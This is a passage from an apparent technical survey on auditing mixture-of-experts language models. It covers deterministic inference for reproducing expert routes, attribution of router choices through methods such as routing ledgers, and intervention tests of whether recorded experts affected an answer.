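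Zheng and colleagues raise the related concern that forcing the experts during training optimises a slightly different model from the one that does its own routing. They also distinguish R3 from an older form of replay, in which the training program records its own routing choices on its first pass and reuses them for later updates. That record keeps training stable, but it can't replace a record from the engine that wrote the answer, because it describes the training program's computation.

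### Routing rules that depend on the batch

In the cases described so far, other users' requests matter only through rounding. They can have a much larger effect if the routing rule takes the whole batch into account.

One such rule caps the number of tokens that each expert accepts. If a batch has $T$ tokens and a layer selects $k$ of $E$ experts, an expert receives $Tk/E$ tokens on average. The designer sets the cap somewhat higher:

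$$C = c\,\frac{T k}{E}, \quad c > 1$$

With 1,024 tokens, $k = 8$, 128 experts and $c = 1.25$, the average load is 64 tokens per expert and the cap is 80. If the router assigns 90 tokens to expert 17, the layer rejects ten of them. It might send those ten to their next-best expert or let them continue with only seven experts. A token can be among the ten even if expert 17 was its highest-scoring expert by a wide margin.

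Other rules select experts based on the whole batch. In expert choice routing, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in the batch until it reaches a quota. A server could also save time by replacing a token's lower-scoring experts with ones already selected for other tokens.

When a path depends on other requests in the batch, exact arithmetic isn't enough to reproduce it. The auditor would need the full batch, including other customers' text, or a record of the final expert choices. That record must be made after the engine applies any cap or substitution, because the router's original choices will include experts that never ran.

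The open models in this section with published routing rules do neither. The rule that Ma and colleagues give for Qwen3 selects the top k experts using each token's own scores. ZAYA1-8B adds load-balancing corrections, but these are fixed after training, like the other weights. Karim's software also ranks the experts separately for each token when it runs OLMoE and GLM-4.5-Air.

Tests also suggest that vLLM and SGLang don't cap the number of tokens per expert or adjust expert choices to the batch when they run Qwen3. Thinking Machines Lab made all 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B identical in vLLM by fixing the order of additions, which probably would not have been enough if vLLM did either. Gond and colleagues report that their method, which also addresses only rounding, gave correct results for Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang. The operator of a closed service could still modify its engine, adding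 a batch-dependent rule to save money without telling customers, so an auditor should ask about this directly.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

An operator can remove the effect of batch size by using batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each token in the same order no matter how many other tokens are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab identifies matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step as the three operations that need this change. The model's other operations treat each number separately, so they have no sums to reorder.

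LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang and tested them on the dense model Qwen3-8B. In normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs, depending on the test and the attention program, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one. To make random sampling repeatable too, LMSYS derives the random numbers from a seed that the operator can save with each request, though an auditor who reprocesses recorded tokens doesn't need it.

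Deterministic inference is substantially slower. LMSYS reports that jobs took 34% longer on average with its two faster attention programs, compared with 61.5% longer with the original implementation by Thinking Machines Lab. It attributes most of the slowdown to kernels that still need optimising, and aims to bring it below 20%. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss in throughput for SGLang's deterministic mode on Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, a job that takes 34% longer has about 26% less throughput. They also found that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, while the standard version reached 527 trillion. They say the batch-invariant version is slower partly because it can't split sums between cores and partly because it doesn't use some features of newer GPUs.

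When LMSYS published its results in September 2025, its deterministic mode supported only dense models, and LMSYS planned to add support for MoE models. Gond and colleagues cite a 2025 code change to vLLM that makes DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, batch-invariant on eight GPUs.

Deterministic mode has to be on when the engine handles the original request. Turning it on only for the audit makes the second run repeatable, but that run may still differ from an original that used normal kernels. In SGLang, the setting applies to the whole server, so it slows every customer's requests. Gond and colleagues ran ten requests together at 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh in normal mode raised the total to 931. When the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

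### Verifying tokens and rolling back

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues propose, mostly limits this overhead to the requests that need it. It relies on most kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape. The engine generates tokens with normal, fast kernels, then runs a fixed number of recent tokens through the model again to verify them. Because this verification pass always has the same shape, its result doesn't depend on the server's load.

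Suppose the last verified token is followed by three new ones. The verification pass processes all four together and predicts the token that should follow each. If the first new token matches the prediction and the second doesn't, the engine keeps the first, replaces the second with the verifier's token and discards the third. It also overwrites the cached attention results with those from the verification pass, because the results can differ slightly even when the tokens match. The engine shows tokens to the user only after verifying them.

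Rollbacks were rare enough to make this practical. In a test with live traffic, more than half of the requests finished without one. With all requests in deterministic mode, the engine recomputed less than 2.5% of tokens in seven of the eight offline workloads and at most 11% in the eighth. In these offline tests, all requests were available from the start. When requests arrived over time, the share was typically above 6% because the batch size varied more. In the experiment with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, 2% below the normal mode.

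If an MoE model will be audited, the engine should log its expert routes during the verification pass, whose results it keeps in the cache, rather than during fast generation. LLM-42 compares tokens, and two passes can produce the same token through different experts. A later run might therefore not reproduce a route logged during fast generation.

The evidence for MoE models is limited so far. Gond and colleagues checked that LLM-42 gives correct results with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they measured its speed only on the dense Llama model. The prototype also can't share cached prefixes between requests or between the turns of a conversation, which would add a lot of computation for a service with long conversations. Users request deterministic output in advance, so the method doesn't help with a complaint about an answer generated in the normal mode.

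### Exact integer arithmetic

Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of the terms doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the available bits. Karim's software, tritify, uses this to run whole models without floating-point numbers. It converts each weight once to an integer between −265,720 and 265,720 and keeps a scale factor for each group of numbers. Lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential. The router compares integer scores, and a fixed rule based on the expert's number breaks ties.

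In Karim's tests, the same input gave identical output bits on different processors. He split OLMoE across six machines, including two Raspberry Pis, and got the same result as on one machine. When he ran GLM-4.5-Air on three machines and on one, the hidden states matched exactly at all 46 layers. The software can also save the routing trace without changing the output. Under the same numerical settings and schedule, this trace was identical on every system he tested, so an auditor could recompute it exactly instead of storing it.

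The method is far from ready for a busy service. GLM-4.5-Air took 633.6 seconds to process a 21-token prompt and answer that the capital of France is Paris, although this includes setup and about 2,500 network exchanges. Karim claims no speed advantage over floating point. The preprint comes from Pelloran, which sells services based on the software. It leaves the full hashes and run logs for a later release, so outsiders can't yet fully check the results.

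Batching could also change the recomputed path. Before a multiplication, tritify converts the incoming numbers to integers using a scale set by the largest of them. If another request in the batch contains a larger number, the scale changes for every request, which could reverse a near-tie between experts. Karim found that a small dense model produced different numbers when it processed a text all at once than when it processed it token by token, though the most probable token was the same at every position. A separate scale for each token would solve this, and he cites another project, detllm, that has made results independent of the batch with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

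An auditor can't use the integer version to recover the exact path of a model that ran in floating point, because the two versions sometimes choose different experts. They differed on 32 decisions in GLM-4.5-Air. To make the exact path recoverable, the operator would have to serve the integer version from the start.

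## Tracing why a router chose its experts

A routing trace can show that expert 17 ran for a certain token at layer 9, but not why. The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, which by that layer combines the token, information from earlier tokens and the output of every expert that has already run for the token. To explain an unusual choice, an auditor has to find out which of these raised expert 17's score above those of the other experts.

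### Dividing a score among earlier layers

Each attention step and each MoE layer adds its output to the hidden state. The total that reaches the router at layer $l$ is therefore a sum:

$$z_l = e + \sum_{c \le l} a_c + \sum_{c < l} m_c$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding (the vector that represents it before the first layer), $a_c$ is the attention output of layer $c$, and $m_c$ is that layer's MoE output. The usual router is linear, so its score for a sum is the sum of its scores for the parts.

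Normalisation complicates this division. Before the router uses the total, the model divides it by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, to keep the numbers in a stable range. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, divide every part by the RMS of the whole:

$$s_{l,i} = \sum_{p} w_{l,i} \cdot \frac{\gamma_l \odot p}{\mathrm{RMS}(z_l)}$$

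The sum runs over all parts $p$ of $z_l$. The vector $w_{l,i}$ holds the router's weights for expert $i$, and $\gamma_l$ is a learned scale for each entry. The contributions add up to the score the router computed.

Suppose the hidden state has only two entries and the learned scales are 1. The embedding contributed (1, 2), an attention step (2, −1) and an earlier expert (4, 0), so the total is (7, 1), with an RMS of 5. The router's weights are (1, 1) for expert A and (0.5, 3) for expert B.

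| Part | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Attention output | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Earlier expert | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total score | 1.6 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

The token by itself favoured B, and the other two parts tipped the choice to A.

Removing a part can change a score by a different amount than the part's contribution. Without the earlier expert's output, the total is (3, 1) and its RMS falls to 2.24. A's score rises from 1.6 to 1.79, even though the missing part's contribution in the table is 0.8 of the original 1.6. B's score rises further, to 2.01, and B wins.

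Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a dense model. They divided the score of the correct next token among the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, and compared each share with the effect of removing that head's output while leaving the other parts unchanged. The shares differed from the true effect by 49% on average. When they retrained the model to work without normalisation, the error fell to zero. A control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation had an error of 58%.

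This error often doesn't affect the choice of experts. Every expert's score is divided by the same positive number, the RMS, so using the old RMS can't change their order. In the example, it would give 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B without the earlier expert. B still scores higher, but the margin is 0.1 instead of 0.22, and the gate weights are wrong too. If a router adds a fixed load-balancing correction to each expert's score, as Kimi K3's does, even the order can be wrong, because the corrections don't scale with the scores.

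An auditor can divide the parts further because an MoE layer's output is a sum over the experts that ran, and an attention output is a sum over heads and earlier tokens. In principle, the auditor could trace an expert's score at layer 9 back to one word in the prompt.

### Which parts influence later routers

Li and colleagues applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B, using web text samples cut to 32 tokens. They measured a part's influence on a router by the variance of its contributions across the layer's experts. A part that adds the same amount to every score has zero variance and can't affect the ranking. In the example above, the variances are 0.12 for the embedding, 0.09 for the attention output and 0.04 for the earlier expert.

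The embedding strongly influenced the routers in the first two MoE layers, but its influence then faded quickly. In OLMoE, attention outputs mattered most to the first four routers. After that, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually had more influence. The other three models showed broadly the same pattern. The experts chosen early in a path therefore help determine which are chosen later.

An output can be large without having much influence on the router, because a router with 64 experts computes only 64 weighted sums of a hidden state that may have thousands of entries. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) examines how selective routers are in six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. Simple classifiers that used only the 2% of entries with the highest magnitude predicted the top-scoring expert with 38% to 78% accuracy, compared with 1% to 4% for a random 2% of entries.

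Influence usually fades with distance, but Li and colleagues found a few experts whose influence persisted or grew. In OLMoE (counting from 0), expert 9 at layer 1 and expert 14 at layer 4 had their greatest influence around layer 6, while the influence of expert 30 at layer 2 increased up to the last layer. An auditor should know about such experts before interpreting a single request, because if expert 9 at layer 1 has the most influence on a suspicious choice, it may well have the most influence in ordinary requests too.

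To test whether variance reflects real influence, Li and colleagues set each layer-1 expert's contributions to later scores to zero and measured how far the top eight experts moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect. Across all layer-1 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.58 to 0.71, depending on the receiving layer. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

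In a second test, Li and colleagues replaced the output of expert 9 at layer 1 with zeros, and the unusual influence of layer 4 also disappeared. They concluded that expert 9 first activates expert 14 at layer 4 and that the two then influence later routers together. Attribution can therefore be misleading, because expert 14 would get credit in a table of contributions for influence it wouldn't have had without expert 9.

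The pattern was similar on mathematics problems, but 32 tokens is much shorter than a real conversation. The main results are also averages that exclude the first token, which behaved differently. In another test, the researchers made OLMoE run its ninth-ranked expert in place of the eighth, and the average pattern of influence barely changed. A near-tie can still change later choices for a particular token, and an average would hide such cases.

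These contributions identify parts of the model but don't give a reason such as "the text is about medicine". In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for such reasons with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break the hidden state into features that ideally each represent one concept. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predicted when it would run, then grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for a random selection.

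Most experts therefore seem to handle a mixture of loosely related material, and a short label such as "the medical expert" would mislead an auditor. Lasy and colleagues generated longer descriptions that combine several features, and tested how well a language model could use them to predict when an expert would run. On gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens an expert usually processes. Even the higher score leaves much of the routing unexplained.

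### A model that keeps a routing record

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, changed the model itself to make part of its routing easier to trace. Their design, Scratchpad-Augmented Mixture-of-Experts (SA-MoE), gives each token a second vector of 128 numbers, called the routing state. The routers use this state together with the hidden state, but the experts never receive it:

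$$s_L = W_L h_L + V_L u_L$$

Here $u_L$ is the routing state that enters layer $L$, and $V_L$ holds the router's weights for it. The state starts at zero. After each MoE layer, a small learned component called the write head uses the shared expert's output to compute a change to the state. The model adds this change and then clips every entry to the range −5 to 5. The realised write is the change that remains after clipping:

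$$\Delta u_l = u_{l+1} - u_l$$

If an entry is at 4.8 and the write head proposes to add 0.6, the realised write is only 0.2.

Because the state starts at zero, it always equals the sum of the realised writes so far. If $v_{L,a}$ and $v_{L,b}$ are the rows of $V_L$ for experts $a$ and $b$, the state's contribution to the margin between them is

$$(v_{L,a} - v_{L,b}) \cdot u_L = \sum_{l<L} (v_{L,a} - v_{L,b}) \cdot \Delta u_l$$

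Javat and Kazakov call the list of terms on the right the "routing ledger", which has one entry for each earlier layer. Normalisation does not complicate this, because the state enters the router unnormalised.

Suppose the state has two entries, three layers have written to it, and the difference between the router's weights for experts $a$ and $b$ at layer 3 is (0.5, −1.0).

| | Realised write | Contribution to the margin |
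|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Layer 1 | (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 |
| Layer 2 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| State entering layer 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

The three entries add up to 0.2, which is also what the router computes from the final state. If the hidden state contributes another 0.3, the full margin is 0.5, and the ledger accounts for only 0.2 of it. The ledger also doesn't show why each layer wrote what it did. Each write depends on the shared expert's output, which in turn depends on the hidden state and all the earlier text.

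### What the routing state costs and how much routers use it

Javat and Kazakov built their models from two small dense ones, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M. They copied each feed-forward network into one shared expert and 16 routed experts, partly randomised the routed copies, and trained the result on about 31 billion tokens. The models have about 1.4 billion parameters and select two experts per token. For each family, they trained an ordinary MoE model, an SA-MoE model and a control whose state keeps only the latest write, each with three random seeds.

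By their count, the state adds 0.62% to the arithmetic operations per token in the SmolLM2 family and 0.34% in the Gemma family. The effect on speed is less clear. With the state, processing a single text of 2,048 tokens on one GPU took 20% longer in SmolLM2 but about 13% less time in Gemma.

The routers depended heavily on the state. When the researchers removed its contribution to a router and left the hidden state unchanged, the selected pair of experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in SmolLM2 and 69.9% in Gemma. If the routers had learned to ignore the state, the ledger would still have been exact, but it wouldn't have helped explain their choices. In the control models, whose state doesn't accumulate, the same test changed about 72% and 58% of the pairs, respectively, so routers also rely on that kind of state.

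The accumulated state is better for tracing influences over long distances. A simple classifier can use the state at one layer to predict the top expert four or eight layers later. Its accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher with SA-MoE than with the control in SmolLM2, and 12.2 points higher in Gemma. By absolute value, all writes except the latest also made up 91.7% of the ledger's total in SmolLM2 and 90.3% in Gemma. In the worked example, they make up 1.1 of 1.2.

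Javat and Kazakov also tested whether the state makes a model worse. Before the evaluation, they set limits relative to the ordinary MoE model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 1%, and the average score on four standard tests could fall by at most one percentage point. SmolLM2 met both limits. Gemma met the perplexity limit, but its result on the standard tests was inconclusive. Its average score changed by −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.66 to +1.35, which includes losses larger than the limit. None of the three seeds exceeded the limit (−0.17, −0.76 and +0.46 points), but three runs are too few to rule out a larger loss.

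### Why an exact ledger doesn't rank causes

The ledger shows how much each write contributed directly to a margin, but an auditor may be more interested in what would have happened without that write. To find out, Javat and Kazakov intervened by removing one write and rerunning the rest of the model. Later routers could then choose different experts, changing the hidden state and the later writes.

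In the worked example, suppose that removing layer 0's write makes the routers at layers 1 and 2 choose different experts, whose outputs raise the hidden state's share of the margin by 0.55. The removal also takes away the write's direct contribution of 0.6, so the margin falls by only 0.05. Removing layer 2's write lowers the margin by exactly 0.1, because there is no other router between that write and layer 3. Layer 2's write therefore has twice the effect of layer 0's, although the ledger ranks layer 0 first and layer 2 last.

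The researchers evaluated several ways of ranking the writes by comparing each ranking with the measured effects of removing them. For 96 routing decisions in each family, they removed every earlier write in turn, 3,120 interventions in all. One alternative to the ledger is gradient × write, which multiplies each write by the rate at which the full margin responds to a small change in the state at that point. Unlike the ledger, it includes effects that pass through later layers. A simpler alternative ranks writes by their size.

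| Ranking method | Rank correlation, SmolLM2 | Rank correlation, Gemma | Found the most influential write, SmolLM2 | Found the most influential write, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 0.369 | 0.823 | 25% | 80% |
| Gradient × write | 0.769 | 0.890 | 77% | 84% |
| Size of write | 0.187 | 0.341 | 14% | 52% |

In SmolLM2, the largest ledger entry was not the main cause in three out of four cases. It was the main cause much more often in Gemma, perhaps because Gemma has 18 layers and SmolLM2 has 30, so indirect effects have fewer chances to arise. The comparison used only one seed per model family, so the gap may not be typical.

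Gradient × write isn't exact either. It uses the effect of a tiny change to estimate the effect of removing a whole write. A tiny change usually doesn't switch any later expert, so the estimate can miss switches that removing the write would cause. When accuracy matters, an auditor could use the gradient to choose a few candidates and then test those by intervention. This would explain the choice of expert, but not whether that choice affected the model's answer.

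### Built-in records and after-the-fact attribution

Javat and Kazakov also tested attribution on their ordinary MoE models, which have no routing state. They adapted the method of Li and colleagues to the margin between the last selected expert and the best excluded one, and compared the resulting ranking of model parts with the effects of removing each part. The rank correlation averaged 0.570 in SmolLM2 and 0.620 in Gemma, while a gradient-based score reached 0.721 and 0.782. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the ledger, because the rankings are of different things, but they show that an auditor can recover useful information about earlier influences without a special architecture.

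The adapted method didn't clearly improve on the much cruder method of ranking the parts by size alone, which gave 0.662 in SmolLM2 and 0.600 in Gemma. Even the gradient-based score identified the most influential part in only 33% of decisions in SmolLM2 and 52% in Gemma. After-the-fact attribution can narrow a search, but its top result is weak evidence by itself.

The main advantage of after-the-fact attribution is that it works on existing models. A developer has to train SA-MoE with its state from the start or add the state through long further training, and nobody has shown that the design works at the scale of a large commercial model. Attribution also covers the whole score and can lead back to earlier words, while the ledger covers only the state and its entries refer only to earlier layers of the same token.

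The ledger's advantage is that an auditor can query a fairly compact record without running the model. At 16 bits per number, the writes take 7,680 bytes per token in the SmolLM2 model, while a bare list of its chosen experts takes 30 bytes. For an ordinary model of the same size, the attention and MoE outputs of every layer would take about 69,000 bytes, nine times as much as the writes. An auditor who can replay the request doesn't need to store the writes or the layer outputs.

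The ledger could be worth storing if replay isn't possible, perhaps because the operator won't release the full weights. To calculate the entries for any margin, an auditor needs only the saved writes, the chosen and best excluded experts, and the router weights that apply to the state. The SmolLM2 model has 61,440 of these weights among its 1.4 billion parameters.

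## Whether the recorded path explains the output

An auditor can know that an expert ran and why the router chose it without knowing whether it affected the answer. The expert may have added almost nothing, or it may have changed the hidden state in a way that later layers don't use. Only an intervention can show whether the answer would have been the same without the expert.

### Removing an expert

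The simplest intervention sets one expert's output to zero at one token. The auditor then checks how much probability the model gives to the next token of the recorded answer, with and without the expert. Researchers usually report the change in loss, where $p^{(-i)}$ is the probability without expert $i$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_i^{(t)} = \log p(x_{t+1}) - \log p^{(-i)}(x_{t+1})$$

If removing the expert lowers the token's probability from 50% to 40%, the loss rises by ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 nats. A negative result means the expert was making the recorded token less likely.

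Some experts strongly affect the output. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a test on a prompt that begins "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. However, the researchers had picked the expert with the largest gate weight, and this was among their strongest results.

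Many other removals have little effect. In the workshop paper *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of the eight experts that ran at a single layer of OLMoE, starting with those with the largest gate weights. In the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to an 8% cut in the correct token's probability. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, equivalent to a 35% cut.

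Even in the last layer, the loss increased very unevenly across positions. The median increase was below 0.02 nats, but in the worst 5% of positions it was more than 2.6 nats, which cuts a token's probability to less than a thirteenth of its original value. An average over many tokens is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the one token an auditor is examining.

Removal has two weaknesses as a test. It leaves the layer with a smaller output than any real route would produce, so part of the effect may come from putting the model in a state it never normally enters. Running the next-best expert instead, with new gate weights, comes closer to testing what would have happened if the router had chosen differently. Removing experts one at a time can also miss joint effects, because if either of two experts can do a job alone, each will look unimportant.

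### Can routing statistics replace the test?

Testing every expert takes a lot of computation. An answer of 1,000 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 384,000 routing events, and each would need its own partial rerun. Judging an expert's importance from statistics the operator already has would take much less computation.

Engineers prune MoE models by ranking experts on a statistic, such as how often the router selects them, and deleting the lowest-ranked ones to make the model smaller. They usually then retrain the rest. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert at a particular token. They tested five layers each from OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

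For each statistic and layer, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they removed the active expert with the highest value of the statistic, then restored it and removed the one with the lowest. If the statistic is a good guide to an expert's importance, the first removal should do more damage. They reported the difference in damage as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more damage at 58% of positions.

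As a control, they repeated the test with each expert's gate weight at the token itself. The averages and counts in the table come from their published results for the 15 layers.

| Statistic | Range of d | Average d | Positive results out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects the expert | −0.13 to 0.16 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Size of the expert's activations | −0.10 to 0.16 | 0.06 | 14 |
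| Average gate weight when selected | −0.10 to 0.13 | 0.01 | 8 |
| Variability of the expert's activations | −0.10 to 0.22 | 0.06 | 12 |
| Control: gate weight at this token | −0.11 to 0.23 | 0.08 | 13 |

None of the 60 results for the first four statistics met the paper's standard, which required a very low p-value on one statistical test and a consistent result on a second. Engmann and colleagues conclude that none of the four predicts an expert's causal importance.

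The data don't rule out a weak relationship. The size of an expert's activations gave a positive result in 14 of 15 layers, which would be surprising if it carried no information. But with an average d of 0.06, using it to pick the more important expert would work only about 53% of the time, so it has little practical use.

The control was meant to show that the test could detect a real effect. Engmann and colleagues count one result as a success, the d of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, but its p-value on the second test was 0.019, above their corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed the 0.222 in the fourth row for failing the same test. It is therefore unclear whether 200 positions were enough to find effects of this size.

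The pruning result has limited bearing on an audit, because pruning concerns which experts a model can do without on all inputs, while an audit concerns one answer. The first four statistics are averages over a large body of text, so their failure shows only that an expert's general activity is a poor guide to its role at a given token.

The control is more relevant, because an engine could log the gate weights of every token. Its results are also discouraging, and further measurements on Qwen1.5-MoE suggest a reason. Experts with larger gate weights tended to change the layer's output more (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74, depending on the layer), but the size of that change correlated much more weakly with its effect on the model's prediction (0.08 to 0.39). All three models choose from about 60 experts per layer, so the findings may not apply to a model like Mixtral, which chooses from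 eight.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic about predicting an expert's influence from a description of what it does. They generated descriptions for 30 OLMoE experts and, for each one, wrote prompts that should trigger it and a word it should promote. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to that word in its layer or among the top eight. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and makes a positive contribution must be in the top eight. The researchers also calculated contributions without removing the experts, so the test doesn't show that the word depended on them.

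### How much a changed route matters

When an auditor recomputes a path and some experts differ from the record, the auditor also needs to know whether those differences could have changed the answer. In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) simulated rounding the values in OLMoE's KV cache to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. This rounding makes the model's predictions slightly worse, partly because its routers choose different experts. Gu forced the routes from one run onto another to measure the effect of the changed routes separately from that of other numerical errors.

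| Cached values | Experts | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Chosen by the routers | 0 |
| Rounded | Chosen by the routers | 0.0757 |
| Rounded | Copied from the normal run | 0.0582 |
| Normal | Copied from the rounded run | 0.0092 |

Restoring the normal routes removed 0.0175 nats, or 23% of the damage. In five other runs, the share averaged 31%. The changed routes did less harm when the cached values were normal (last row), so the two kinds of error made each other worse. These results come from a small pilot by an independent researcher. When he used a program that actually stores the cache in 4 bits, the estimated share was 19%, and the confidence interval included zero.

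Gu also tested whether the routing margin could identify harmful changes. The margin was fairly good at detecting that the set of experts had changed (AUROC 0.772), but among tokens where the set had changed, it was no better than chance at telling harmful changes from the rest (AUROC 0.490). Many changes helped. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful changes added 0.204 nats and beneficial ones removed 0.182.

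Routes also change when the prompt changes, and it is tempting to credit the new experts with the new answer. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, tested this by running questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. The example changes both the hidden state $h$ and the gate weights $g_i$. If $h'$ and $g'_i$ are the values with the example, the change in a layer's routed output is

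$$\Delta y = \underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\,E_i(h)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,\big(E_i(h') - E_i(h)\big)}_{\text{content}}$$

An expert that doesn't run has a gate weight of zero. The first term is the effect the new route would have on the old hidden state, and the second is the effect it has on the new hidden state.

The researchers then ran three models without the worked example and added only the routing term to every MoE layer. This changed the most probable next token in 3.1% to 4.0% of positions, less than half as many as the worked example changed. Random changes of the same size had 58% to 74% as much effect as the routing term, so most of the routing effect seems to come from disturbing the model at all, and less from the particular experts involved. The content term had at least 5.6 times the effect of a random change of the same size, which makes its effect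 much more specific.

The amount of change in a layer was also a poor guide to how much reached the rest of the model. On medical questions, the routing term in Qwen3-30B-A3B was 13% as large as the layer's output, but only 2% as large as the hidden state to which the model adds that output. For OLMoE, the figures were 12% and 6%. Caruzzo and colleagues recommend first measuring the routing term relative to the hidden state, then running an intervention when a decision depends on the result.

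### Whether a better route was available

An auditor investigating a mistake may suspect that the router sent a token to the wrong experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* examines how often a better choice was available. The researchers collected a model's solutions to mathematics problems, using only solutions they had verified as correct. At each token, they compared the route the model had used with 32 alternatives that ran the same number of experts.

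To generate an alternative route, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selected the top k. They then recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution. A route counts as better if it gives that token a higher probability.

For most tokens, the route hardly mattered. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 79% of tokens were "confident", meaning that alternative routes gave the correct token an average probability above 90%. The best alternative improved on the actual route by only 0.2 percentage points. Tokens were "fragile" if the alternatives gave the correct token an average probability of 50% or less. On these tokens, the route made a large difference in all four models.

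| Model, last MoE layer | Fragile tokens | Probability on the actual route | Probability on the best route tested | Actual route was the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| OLMoE | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 6.4% |

By chance, the actual route would be the best of the 33 routes 3% of the time, and three of the four routers did worse than that. The paper calls the routers uninformative on fragile tokens, which is somewhat too strong. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the actual route was among the ten best for 36.7% of these tokens, compared with 30% by chance. OLMoE's router also clearly beat the average alternative, which by definition gave fragile tokens a probability of at most 50%.

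The gap between the actual and best routes also overstates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers chose the best route after seeing the correct token, which a router can't do.

The paper traces the gap to the way developers train routers. After each prediction, training adjusts every expert score in the direction that would have reduced the loss. For a token's score $s_j$ for expert $j$, the rate of change of the loss is

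$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \cdot \big(E_j(h) - y\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the combined output of the selected experts, and $\nabla_y \mathcal{L}$ is how the loss changes with a small change in $y$. For an expert that ran, the formula compares its output with the combined output and raises its score if giving it more weight would have lowered the loss. An expert that didn't run has no output to compare, so the prediction loss produces no gradient that would raise its score, even if the expert would have doubled the probability of the correct token. Load balancing can make the router select rarely used experts more often, but it does so based on how much they are used, not on whether they would have improved the prediction.

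To test whether a router could learn to choose better routes, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router in two of the models, using the alternative routes that had worked best. This changed less than 0.001% of the parameters and slightly improved results on competition mathematics. By their own measure, though, most of the problem remained. On fragile tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap between the actual and best routes grew from 19.2 to 20.5 percentage points.

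Suppose a model gave the wrong dose for a medicine, and running another expert in the last layer produces the right one. This swap shows that the wrong answer depended on the route, but not that the router malfunctioned. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, at least one alternative route beat the actual one on over 99% of fragile tokens, even though all the solutions were correct.

### Information in the routing that the model may not use

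Router scores can reveal something about an answer without causing it. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) studied this in *RouteVerify* with 290 pairs of mathematical solutions. In each pair, one solution was correct and the other had an error in its latest step. They asked nine MoE models to judge whether the latest step was correct.

In the eight models where researchers tried it, a simple classifier could tell correct steps from wrong ones using only the router scores, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. They then kept the text the same but replaced the router scores for one solution with those recorded for its partner, at every MoE layer and for every token of the step. This reversed the verdict in 6% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size.

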